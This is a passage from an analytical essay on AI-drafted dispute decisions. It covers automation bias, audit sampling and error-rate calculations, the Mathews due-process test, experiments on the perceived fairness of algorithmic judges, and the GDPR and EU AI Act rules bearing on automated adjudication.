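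Many rules also have no agreed set of correct answers to test a model against. British Columbia's tribunal, for example, reached two opposite rulings about X under the "every reasonable effort" test. A model that always gave the same answer would be more consistent, but that alone wouldn't show it was more accurate.

In disputes with a clear rule, such as whether a parcel arrived by a certain date, applying the rule more strictly is an improvement. In other disputes, testers should ask people what the rule requires in each file and whether they would defend that result. If people often would not defend the required result for one type of claim, the rule needs changing. Letting a model make exceptions case by case would hide the problem from the people who can change the rule.

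### Checking someone else's draft

Every system described here relies on a person to catch the AI's errors. Gorer worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of AI output, and cites research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases along with ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial shows that trained professionals let planted errors through, but it was small and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it.

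In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants, including 1,345 civil servants, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be deference to any recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see an algorithm's risk assessment at a defendant's first hearing. They reported in 2025 that seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail.

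There seems to be no comparable trial with arbitrators reviewing draft awards. Half the suggestions in the doctors' trial were wrong. If only 5% of draft awards are wrong, an arbitrator reads 19 good drafts for every bad one, which gives her a reason to trust the next draft and less practice at finding faults. But she has also read the parties' arguments against each other, and the losing side has usually pointed out the weakness she should look for.

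The order of work probably matters too. At the AAA, the arbitrator edits the AI's summaries and analysis before she gets the draft award, so she never sees the case without the AI's framing. An institution could ask her to read the two sides' statements first and write a one-sentence provisional result. If her result differed from the draft, she would have to work out why. This would reduce the advertised savings, and an institution could measure the reduction by trying this on a random half of its cases.

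### Testing one million decisions

Suppose an institution uses AI to draft decisions in one million disputes a year. It could measure accuracy by taking a random sample of finished files, removing the draft and the outcome, and having three qualified people decide each one separately. *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI on German legal problems, uses a similar design, with three blind reviews for each of 45 answers. The writer of each problem also graded the answers, but the researchers excluded those grades when they measured agreement because the writer already knew the intended solution. An institution should likewise keep the original arbitrator off the panel.

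Human reviewers will also disagree with each other. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), groups of three legal experts scored 50 simulated mediations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.34 on how satisfied the parties would be and 0.61 on the risk of a lawsuit. An AI that disagrees with one expert on satisfaction may therefore be no worse than another expert.

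For yes-or-no disputes, human disagreement can serve as the baseline. Let *h* be the share of files that a panel member gets wrong and *a* the share that the AI gets wrong. If everyone makes mistakes independently:

two panel members disagree on 2*h*(1 − *h*) of the files

the AI and a panel member disagree on *a* + *h* − 2*ah* of the files

If panel members disagree with each other on 12% of files and with the AI on 16%, a panel member's error rate (*h*) is about 6.4% and the AI's (*a*) is about 11%, nearly twice as high. Treating the 16% as the AI's error rate would overstate it by about half. The calculation fails if the AI and the panel make the same mistakes, for example because a forged photo fooled them all. It also misses errors caused by incomplete files. For example, the panel would agree with a default decision against someone who never received the notice, so the institution should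 contact the absent party in a few default cases.

The sample can be small compared with the number of disputes. To estimate an error rate *p* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it takes

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

files. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 files. The number would be almost the same for ten million disputes.

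In one million disputes, an error rate of 5% means 50,000 wrong decisions. If the errors are spread evenly, one person in 20 gets the wrong result in every type of claim. But the errors could all fall in one type with 100,000 disputes, such as claims that an AI made false statements about someone's court record. Half the people in that group would then get the wrong result, and the overall error rate would still be 5%.

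If the auditors sorted their results by type, they would notice the bad group, since about 180 of the 1,825 files would come from it. They would probably miss a bad group of only 2,000 disputes, because the sample would contain about four of them. Drawing a fixed number of files from every type is safer. With 385 files per type, the margin of error is at most five percentage points, and about two if the true rate is 5%. Ten types would take 3,850 files, and the institution would have to weight the results by the size of each type to get the overall rate.

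Institutions need to treat different groups of people equally, but may not know which group a claimant belongs to. They can test for unequal treatment by rewriting some claims as someone writing in a second language might, without changing the facts, and running both versions through the AI. If the outcomes differ, the AI is reacting to the writing. The same method can test whether it reacts to a claim's length or to polish added by the claimant's chatbot.

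Appeals are a cheaper way to spot errors, though they can't measure the error rate. Suppose people appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, and a person who hasn't seen the AI's draft decides every appeal correctly.

| | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad claim type (100,000 disputes) | 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 (83%) |
| All other types (900,000 disputes) | 0 | 18,000 | 0 |
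| Total | 50,000 | 24,000 | 5,000 (21%) |

The total of 21% might not alarm anyone, but with 83% in one type, the institution should stop drafting decisions of that type that week. It would also have to reopen the other 45,000 wrong decisions, since the people affected never appealed.

The results apply only to the model that the institution tested. Developers replace models every few months, and an institution may change its instructions to the model even more often. The institution should keep a set of files that panels have already decided, hide them from the vendor, and run the model on them again after every change. If a new model changed 60 results out of 1,825, fixing 25 errors and making 35 new ones, the error rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. But about 33,000 people in a million would get a different result than under the old model.

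Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* proposes recording the model and its version in every case, which would make it possible to find decisions drafted by a faulty model. It also suggests having several models decide together, like a tribunal. That would average out one model's quirks but not errors the models share.

Testing costs little next to the review of every draft. Ten minutes each for one million drafts comes to about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full time. Compare that with other uses of staff time, assuming that a panel member needs an hour per file:

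| Work | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three panel members on a random sample | 1,825 | 5,475 |
| Three panel members on 385 files from each of ten types | 3,850 | 11,550 |
| Ten minutes on every draft | 1,000,000 | about 167,000 |
| 100 minutes on every dispute in the bad type | 100,000 | about 167,000 |

The institution can measure what share of errors reviewers catch in ten minutes by planting errors in some drafts and removing them before it issues the decisions. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly change 1% of the good drafts. Across the million drafts, they would fix 30,000 of the 50,000 errors and add 9,500 new ones, leaving 29,500 in total. Each net correction would take about eight hours of review.

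If the audit had already traced the errors to one claim type, people could decide those 100,000 disputes from the beginning, with 100 minutes for each. At the panel members' error rate of 6.4%, they would make about 6,400 errors in the same number of hours. The other 900,000 decisions would go out with no human check except a continuing audit, which would be hard to defend to anyone promised a human arbitrator. The EU's AI Act would also be an obstacle in many cases, because it classes AI that helps courts or arbitrators apply the law to the facts as high-risk and requires those who use such systems to keep people overseeing them.

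## Keeping the process legitimate

An office that sent out 900,000 AI decisions and checked them only by audit could make fewer mistakes than one whose staff spent ten minutes on every draft. Many people who lost would still object, some saying that the office has no right to decide their case by machine and others that they don't trust the result. An institution can answer one of these objections without answering the other.

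### Authority without acceptance, and acceptance without authority

The US Supreme Court's right to decide cases comes from the Constitution and does not depend on public approval. Lower courts have to follow its rulings even when it is unpopular. Lotz (2026), in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*, reports a September Gallup poll in which 34% of Americans approved of the Court's job performance and 61% disapproved. Job approval is only a rough measure of acceptance, because people can dislike the Court's rulings and still think it is the right body to make them.

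People can also rely on rulings from a tribunal that has no authority to make them. In October 2024 police in Ahmedabad, India, arrested a man who they said had run a fake arbitration tribunal for about five years. He had made his office look like a courtroom, and people relied on his rulings in land disputes.

People might be just as happy to use a quick and polite AI tribunal that no law had authorized, so good survey results wouldn't answer an objection based on authority. Paar (2026) makes such an objection, arguing that AI judges would require a "radical reconceptualization" of the judiciary's role in democratic societies.

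### What a fair procedure includes

Lawyers disagree about the details, but most lists include a hearing, reasons, an impartial decider and a way to appeal.

In a hearing, each side learns the case against it and can answer, in person or in writing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, point out that a machine that can't respond to reasons therefore can't adjudicate. A tester can check whether a language model responds to reasons without settling what it understands. She can add a sound argument to one side's case, then swap it for an irrelevant one of the same length, and see which changes the result.

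Written reasons for a decision let the losing party see whether the decider understood the case, and they give an appeal something to examine. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any result, so its reasons are weaker evidence of how it reached the decision. If a draft decision attributes the outcome to a late delivery, a tester can change the delivery date and see whether the outcome changes.

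An impartial decider gains nothing from deciding one way or the other. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received a share of the costs only when he convicted. US medical-billing arbitrators have a similar incentive to accept disputes, because they earn nothing when they reject one as ineligible. Using AI to help decide disputes about AI content raises a further problem, because a few companies make the strongest models and several of them are defendants. If a judge used a Google model to summarize the solar company Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, Wolf River could reasonably object even if the summary was perfect. If the judge used a competitor's model instead, Google might object.

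*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. It also suggests that AI might handle repetitive small claims if both sides submit their claims and objections on digital forms, but warns that people who know more about AI could gain an unfair advantage in such a process.

### Why people accept decisions against them

The psychologist Tom Tyler asked 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts in 1984, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, even when the outcome was unfavorable. People who saw the law as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed it.

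People seem to value the chance to speak even when it can't help them. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, students who could comment only after the experimenter had decided still rated the procedure as fairer than students who couldn't comment at all. Institutions can use this effect honestly or dishonestly. For example, a company could add a comment box to its refund form, ignore the comments and still receive fewer complaints.

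Tyler's evidence is limited because he relied on people's own reports of whether they obeyed the law, and because people who already trust the courts may be readier to call their procedures fair. The political scientist James Gibson found little evidence that views of procedure led people to accept US Supreme Court decisions. The theory seems more reliable for people who have been through a process than for those who have only heard about one.

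### Justice in a mass program

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) that an agency deciding huge numbers of claims should not imitate a court. He studied the US disability benefits program and described three ideas of justice: a court weighs what two opponents deserve, a professional such as a doctor does what is best for the client, and a bureaucracy applies the program's rules as accurately as it can at a reasonable cost. Mashaw thought the third idea suited the disability program best, and that good instructions, training and quality checks could do more for claimants than court review, which reaches only a small share of cases.

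The random audits in the previous section fit his approach, and so does fixing the rule behind a run of bad decisions, whether or not anybody appeals. But his argument doesn't justify cheap automation. Robodebt fails both his standard and a court's, because averaging people's income produced false debts.

Mashaw's standard works best when an agency wants accurate results and someone can check the facts. An insurer has less reason to look for claims it wrongly refused, because it keeps the money. Some disputes about AI content also depend more on values than on facts, such as whether an altered picture of a politician is satire or abuse. An audit can't measure accuracy in these cases if the auditors can't agree on the right answer.

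### The *Mathews* test on three disputes

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure the Constitution requires when the government takes something from a person. An agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after collecting medical reports and letting him reply in writing. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

Under the *Mathews* test, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the public cost of that safeguard. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a hearing later and would get back pay if he won. Getting a decision from that hearing usually took more than a year. According to the dissent, his family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

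The two sides disagreed about the risk of a mistake. Between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions were reversed, depending on which ones they counted. The higher figure covered only appealed decisions, so it has the same weakness as the reversal rates for platforms and insurers.

The test can be written roughly as a formula. A safeguard is worth having if

*r* × *L* > *C*

where *r* is the fall in the chance of a mistake, *L* is what a mistake costs the person and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. The Constitution doesn't bind a shop, but a shop can use the same reasoning. The table applies it to a $50 refund and a benefit of $1,500 a month, with invented figures.

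| Safeguard | *r* | *L* | Worth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every refused refund | 6% | $50 | $3 | $4 |
| A person checks only the refusals that customers contest | 50% | $50 | $25 | $4 |
| Hearing before the benefit stops, if the claimant can't get back pay | 6% | $18,000 | $1,080 | $1,000 |
| Hearing before the benefit stops, if the claimant gets back pay after a year | 6% | $6,000 | $360 | $1,000 |

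Checking every refund costs more than it is worth, but checking only the contested ones is well worth the cost if half of them are wrong. For the benefit, the result depends on the $6,000, a guess at the harm of going without money for a year and then receiving it all. The hearing would be worth its cost if that harm were more than about $16,700, which it easily could be for a family that loses its home. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

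Removing a deepfake affects the private interests of both the person depicted and the person who posted it. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests, 950 of them valid, and needs a week to hear from the posters. Removing everything first would take down 50 lawful pictures for that week, while hearing the posters first would leave 950 fake nudes online. Waiting would make sense only if losing a lawful picture for a week was at least 19 times as bad as having a fake nude online for a week. The platform should therefore remove the images first and hear the posters promptly afterwards. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove the images but does not require them to hear the posters.

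AI can also make safeguards cheaper. An automated interview that cost $5 and cut errors in benefit decisions by one percentage point would be worth $60 even with back pay. Under the *Mathews* test, the lower cost is a reason to give people more procedure, though an institution short of money may use AI to give them less.

Mashaw criticized the test in the year the Court announced it for valuing procedure mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. By that reasoning, a person who is certain to lose would get no hearing, since a hearing couldn't change the result. Tyler's work suggests that this person may still care a great deal about being heard.

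### Experiments on human and AI deciders

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how people react when a machine decides. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read about a man who failed to get a refund on a $2,500 camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision was made by either a person or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

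| Average fairness rating | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund refused | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail refused | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Maximum sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 |

On average, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower for fairness than the human decider. But the type of case mattered more than the type of decider, and people rated an algorithm that refused bail as fairer than a human who refused a refund. They may have thought that John, who was refused the refund, was right about the camera.

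A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, found that people rated human judges 0.58 points higher than algorithms, about a third of a standard deviation. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and a decision that people could follow step by step raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference in these gains between human judges and algorithms. Together the gains roughly equal the gap, so an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither, but lower than a human judge who offered both.

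Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the feeling that John had a voice accounted for only 2%. The estimates rest on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data. If the estimates are right, publishing good error rates could do more for an AI tribunal than giving it a sympathetic manner.

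Written reasons may also help. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human decisions, largely closing the gap between the two. Their 4,250 participants judged decisions about refugee placement, daycare and university admission, so the result may not apply to disputes between two parties.

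Adding a human reviewer closes the gap in perceived fairness more easily. Three of the same researchers and two colleagues ran two further experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 people. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated an algorithm with a human reviewer as fair as a human judge, even when the reviewer did very little. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. An official who signs a batch of refusals in seconds might satisfy the public just as well as one who reads the files.

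Other studies mostly agree. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones, though their 264 participants were too few to rule out a modest difference. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that 1,800 Americans generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. The study measured legitimacy as well as fairness, which may explain why its result differs. People may think a judge who uses AI runs a fair hearing but is less entitled to her job.

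Black participants in that study trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who expects bias from a human judge has less reason to object to an algorithm. The human reviewer in the 2026 experiments only partly reassured Black liberals, which fits this explanation.

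People's views of AI deciders also depend on whether researchers ask before or after the decision. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how to redistribute money, but they rated the decisions more favorably when a human had made them. An institution that lets people choose an AI decider in advance could still face complaints from them afterwards.

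None of these experiments involved people with real cases. The 2020 and 2021 participants also answered before ChatGPT existed, so the algorithm they imagined may have been very different from a language model that answers questions.

### What surveys show

Americans have more confidence in state courts than in most other public institutions. In a 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), 62% had a great deal of or some confidence in them, compared with 51% for the US Supreme Court, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*. The NCSC also reports overwhelming support for AI that translates documents or simplifies legal language.

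People are much warier of AI when it makes the decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of the health care tasks Pew listed, translating for patients had the most support and deciding insurance claims had the least. Most people wanted a human to review what the AI did. Deciding insurance claims is the closest of those tasks to adjudication, so people are probably wary of AI deciding court cases too.

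European surveys have similar results. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli et al., 2026) cites a German study of 71 uses of AI in which people saw deciding legal cases as high-risk and of limited benefit to society. It also lists a Dutch study among those that found low approval for AI in the legal system. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes what seems to be the same Dutch study as finding that its 958 participants rated automated judicial decisions as more useful than those of human experts. Both descriptions can be accurate, since people may find AI useful and still not want it to decide cases.

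### Current law

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have ruled on whether software could be such a tribunal. It has often ruled on delays, and has found more than a thousand violations by Italy alone because of slow proceedings. A court with human judges can therefore still violate the Convention if it takes too long.

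Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. That reasoning could also apply to an official who signs whatever the software recommends. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in a 2025 law.

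The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include AI that helps judges, don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as December 2, 2027. Suppliers will then have to manage risks, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Systems already on the market can get a grace period, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

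The high-risk category also has gaps. Kieslich and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a citizen asking a chatbot for legal advice, although bad advice can lose a case. For dispute resolution outside court, the Act's preamble refers to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The rules would therefore cover AI that drafts binding arbitration awards, but they may not cover AI that drafts decisions for the EU's ODS bodies, because those decisions don't bind anyone.

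Another part of the amending law may prevent some disputes from arising. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

US law has no general equivalent to the GDPR's Article 22. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Due process binds only the government, so people in private arbitration depend mostly on their contract. For example, the American Arbitration Association's AI tool can be used only if both sides agree.

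### Human judges for the rich

Critics of automated justice fear that it will divide people by wealth. Institutions automate small claims first because human time costs too much relative to the award, and small claims matter most to people with little money. Wealthy people and companies would keep human judges for their large disputes, and politicians would hear few complaints about the machines because influential people would rarely face them.

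Past failures support part of this argument, since Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare model harmed people who depended on government benefits. But the American Arbitration Association offered its AI arbitrator first to construction companies, and businesses may want quick decisions as much as anyone. The existing system is also far from equal. Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts lost nearly all their cases before chatbots, and 2Civility reports that more Americans than ever said in the 2025 survey that people don't experience the justice system equally.

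The fear is most justified when people have to pay to reach a human. Someone wrongly refused $800 would have good reason to pay a $200 appeal fee but might not have the money. Free appeals remove that barrier, and the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already charges customers nothing. A fair system would also give more human time to people for whom the same sum matters more. An $800 error can cause one claimant to miss a rent payment and barely affect another, but a rule based only on claim size treats them alike.

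### Who controls the model

Critics also worry that private interests could secretly control decisions. A bribed judge can affect a few hundred cases a year, and others in the courthouse may notice. Someone who changed the instructions of a model deciding one million disputes could shift half a percent of them, or 5,000 outcomes. A random audit of 1,825 files, with a margin of error of one percentage point, would probably miss that. Rerunning the model on a fixed, hidden set of 1,825 test files would work better, since about nine results would change. This works only if the institution has recorded the earlier results and knows how much they normally vary.

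Winter, a legal scholar, thinks that solutions to discrimination and opacity exist or are coming, but that nobody yet knows how to protect judicial independence if AI becomes capable of judging. A government could put pressure on one supplier much more easily than on a thousand judges. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares courts in the US, the UK, Australia and China, and argues that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" are interpreted in fundamentally different ways. A supplier's promise of transparency is therefore of little use to a court unless the contract specifies which records the court can see.

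The evidence so far favors the critics. The families suing UnitedHealth, for example, won't see nH Predict's rules, data or source code. Defenders reply that human reasoning is hidden too, and that a developer can run a model a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. That is an advantage, but only for people with access to the model. A court could insist on access before buying a system, but a consumer whose contract sends her to a private arbitrator has no such bargaining power.

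### Law that stops developing

Judges change the law when they decide that an old rule doesn't fit a new case, so a system that always follows existing rules could keep the law from adapting. Posner and Saran (2026) raise this danger in *Silicon Formalism*, which found that GPT-5 followed the law more closely than federal judges did. Some legal scholars, known as legal realists, think that judges' departures from the rules help the law develop and keep public support. On that view, a machine that never departed from the rules could weaken the law. *Judge AI* also found that language models decided more like law students than like experienced judges.

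The car accident experiment only weakly supports the realists, because the judges' departures didn't look like mercy. Posner and Saran note that in half of the cases the judges applied a flexible standard, which may have allowed more than one reasonable answer.

Private settlement already stops much law from developing, even without AI. Most mass arbitrations, for example, end without a ruling. By contrast, Jake Moffatt's C$812 claim led to a public ruling that an airline is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. AI might have decided the case the same way, since the principle was old, but other people can use the ruling only because the tribunal published it.

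An institution could publish all its decisions, with names removed where necessary, and send new legal questions to human judges. Software trained on old cases may not detect that a question is new, so the parties should be able to ask for a judge. A random sample of disputes should also go to judges. At one million disputes a year, a sample of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 human decisions, far more than most appeal courts publish annually.

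### Delay, or no decision at all

Defenders of automation say that critics compare it with a careful human judge whom most people will never meet. In many disputes, the alternative is a long wait or no decision. According to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025), 71% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year, and only half of the 443 judges and court staff surveyed said they had enough time for their work. The figures come from *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) by Thomson Reuters, which sells software to courts, but the federal filing data also show that courts are under strain.

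The argument for automated decisions is strongest for small claims. US medical-billing arbitration shows that people can decide millions of disputes if someone pays them about $540 per dispute, but nobody will pay that for a $50 refund. The argument is also strong for deepfakes, which can spread long before a person decides. It is weaker for a disability benefit worth $18,000 a year, because a government that says it can't afford a hearing is choosing how to spend its money.

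The defenders' argument also depends on who wants the decision. A quick and mostly accurate machine helps a woman who asks a platform to remove a deepfake, because the deepfake stays up if nobody decides. But a person accused by the government of owing money is better off without a decision. If Australia had been unable to process its Robodebt cases, about 433,000 people would never have received an unlawful demand.
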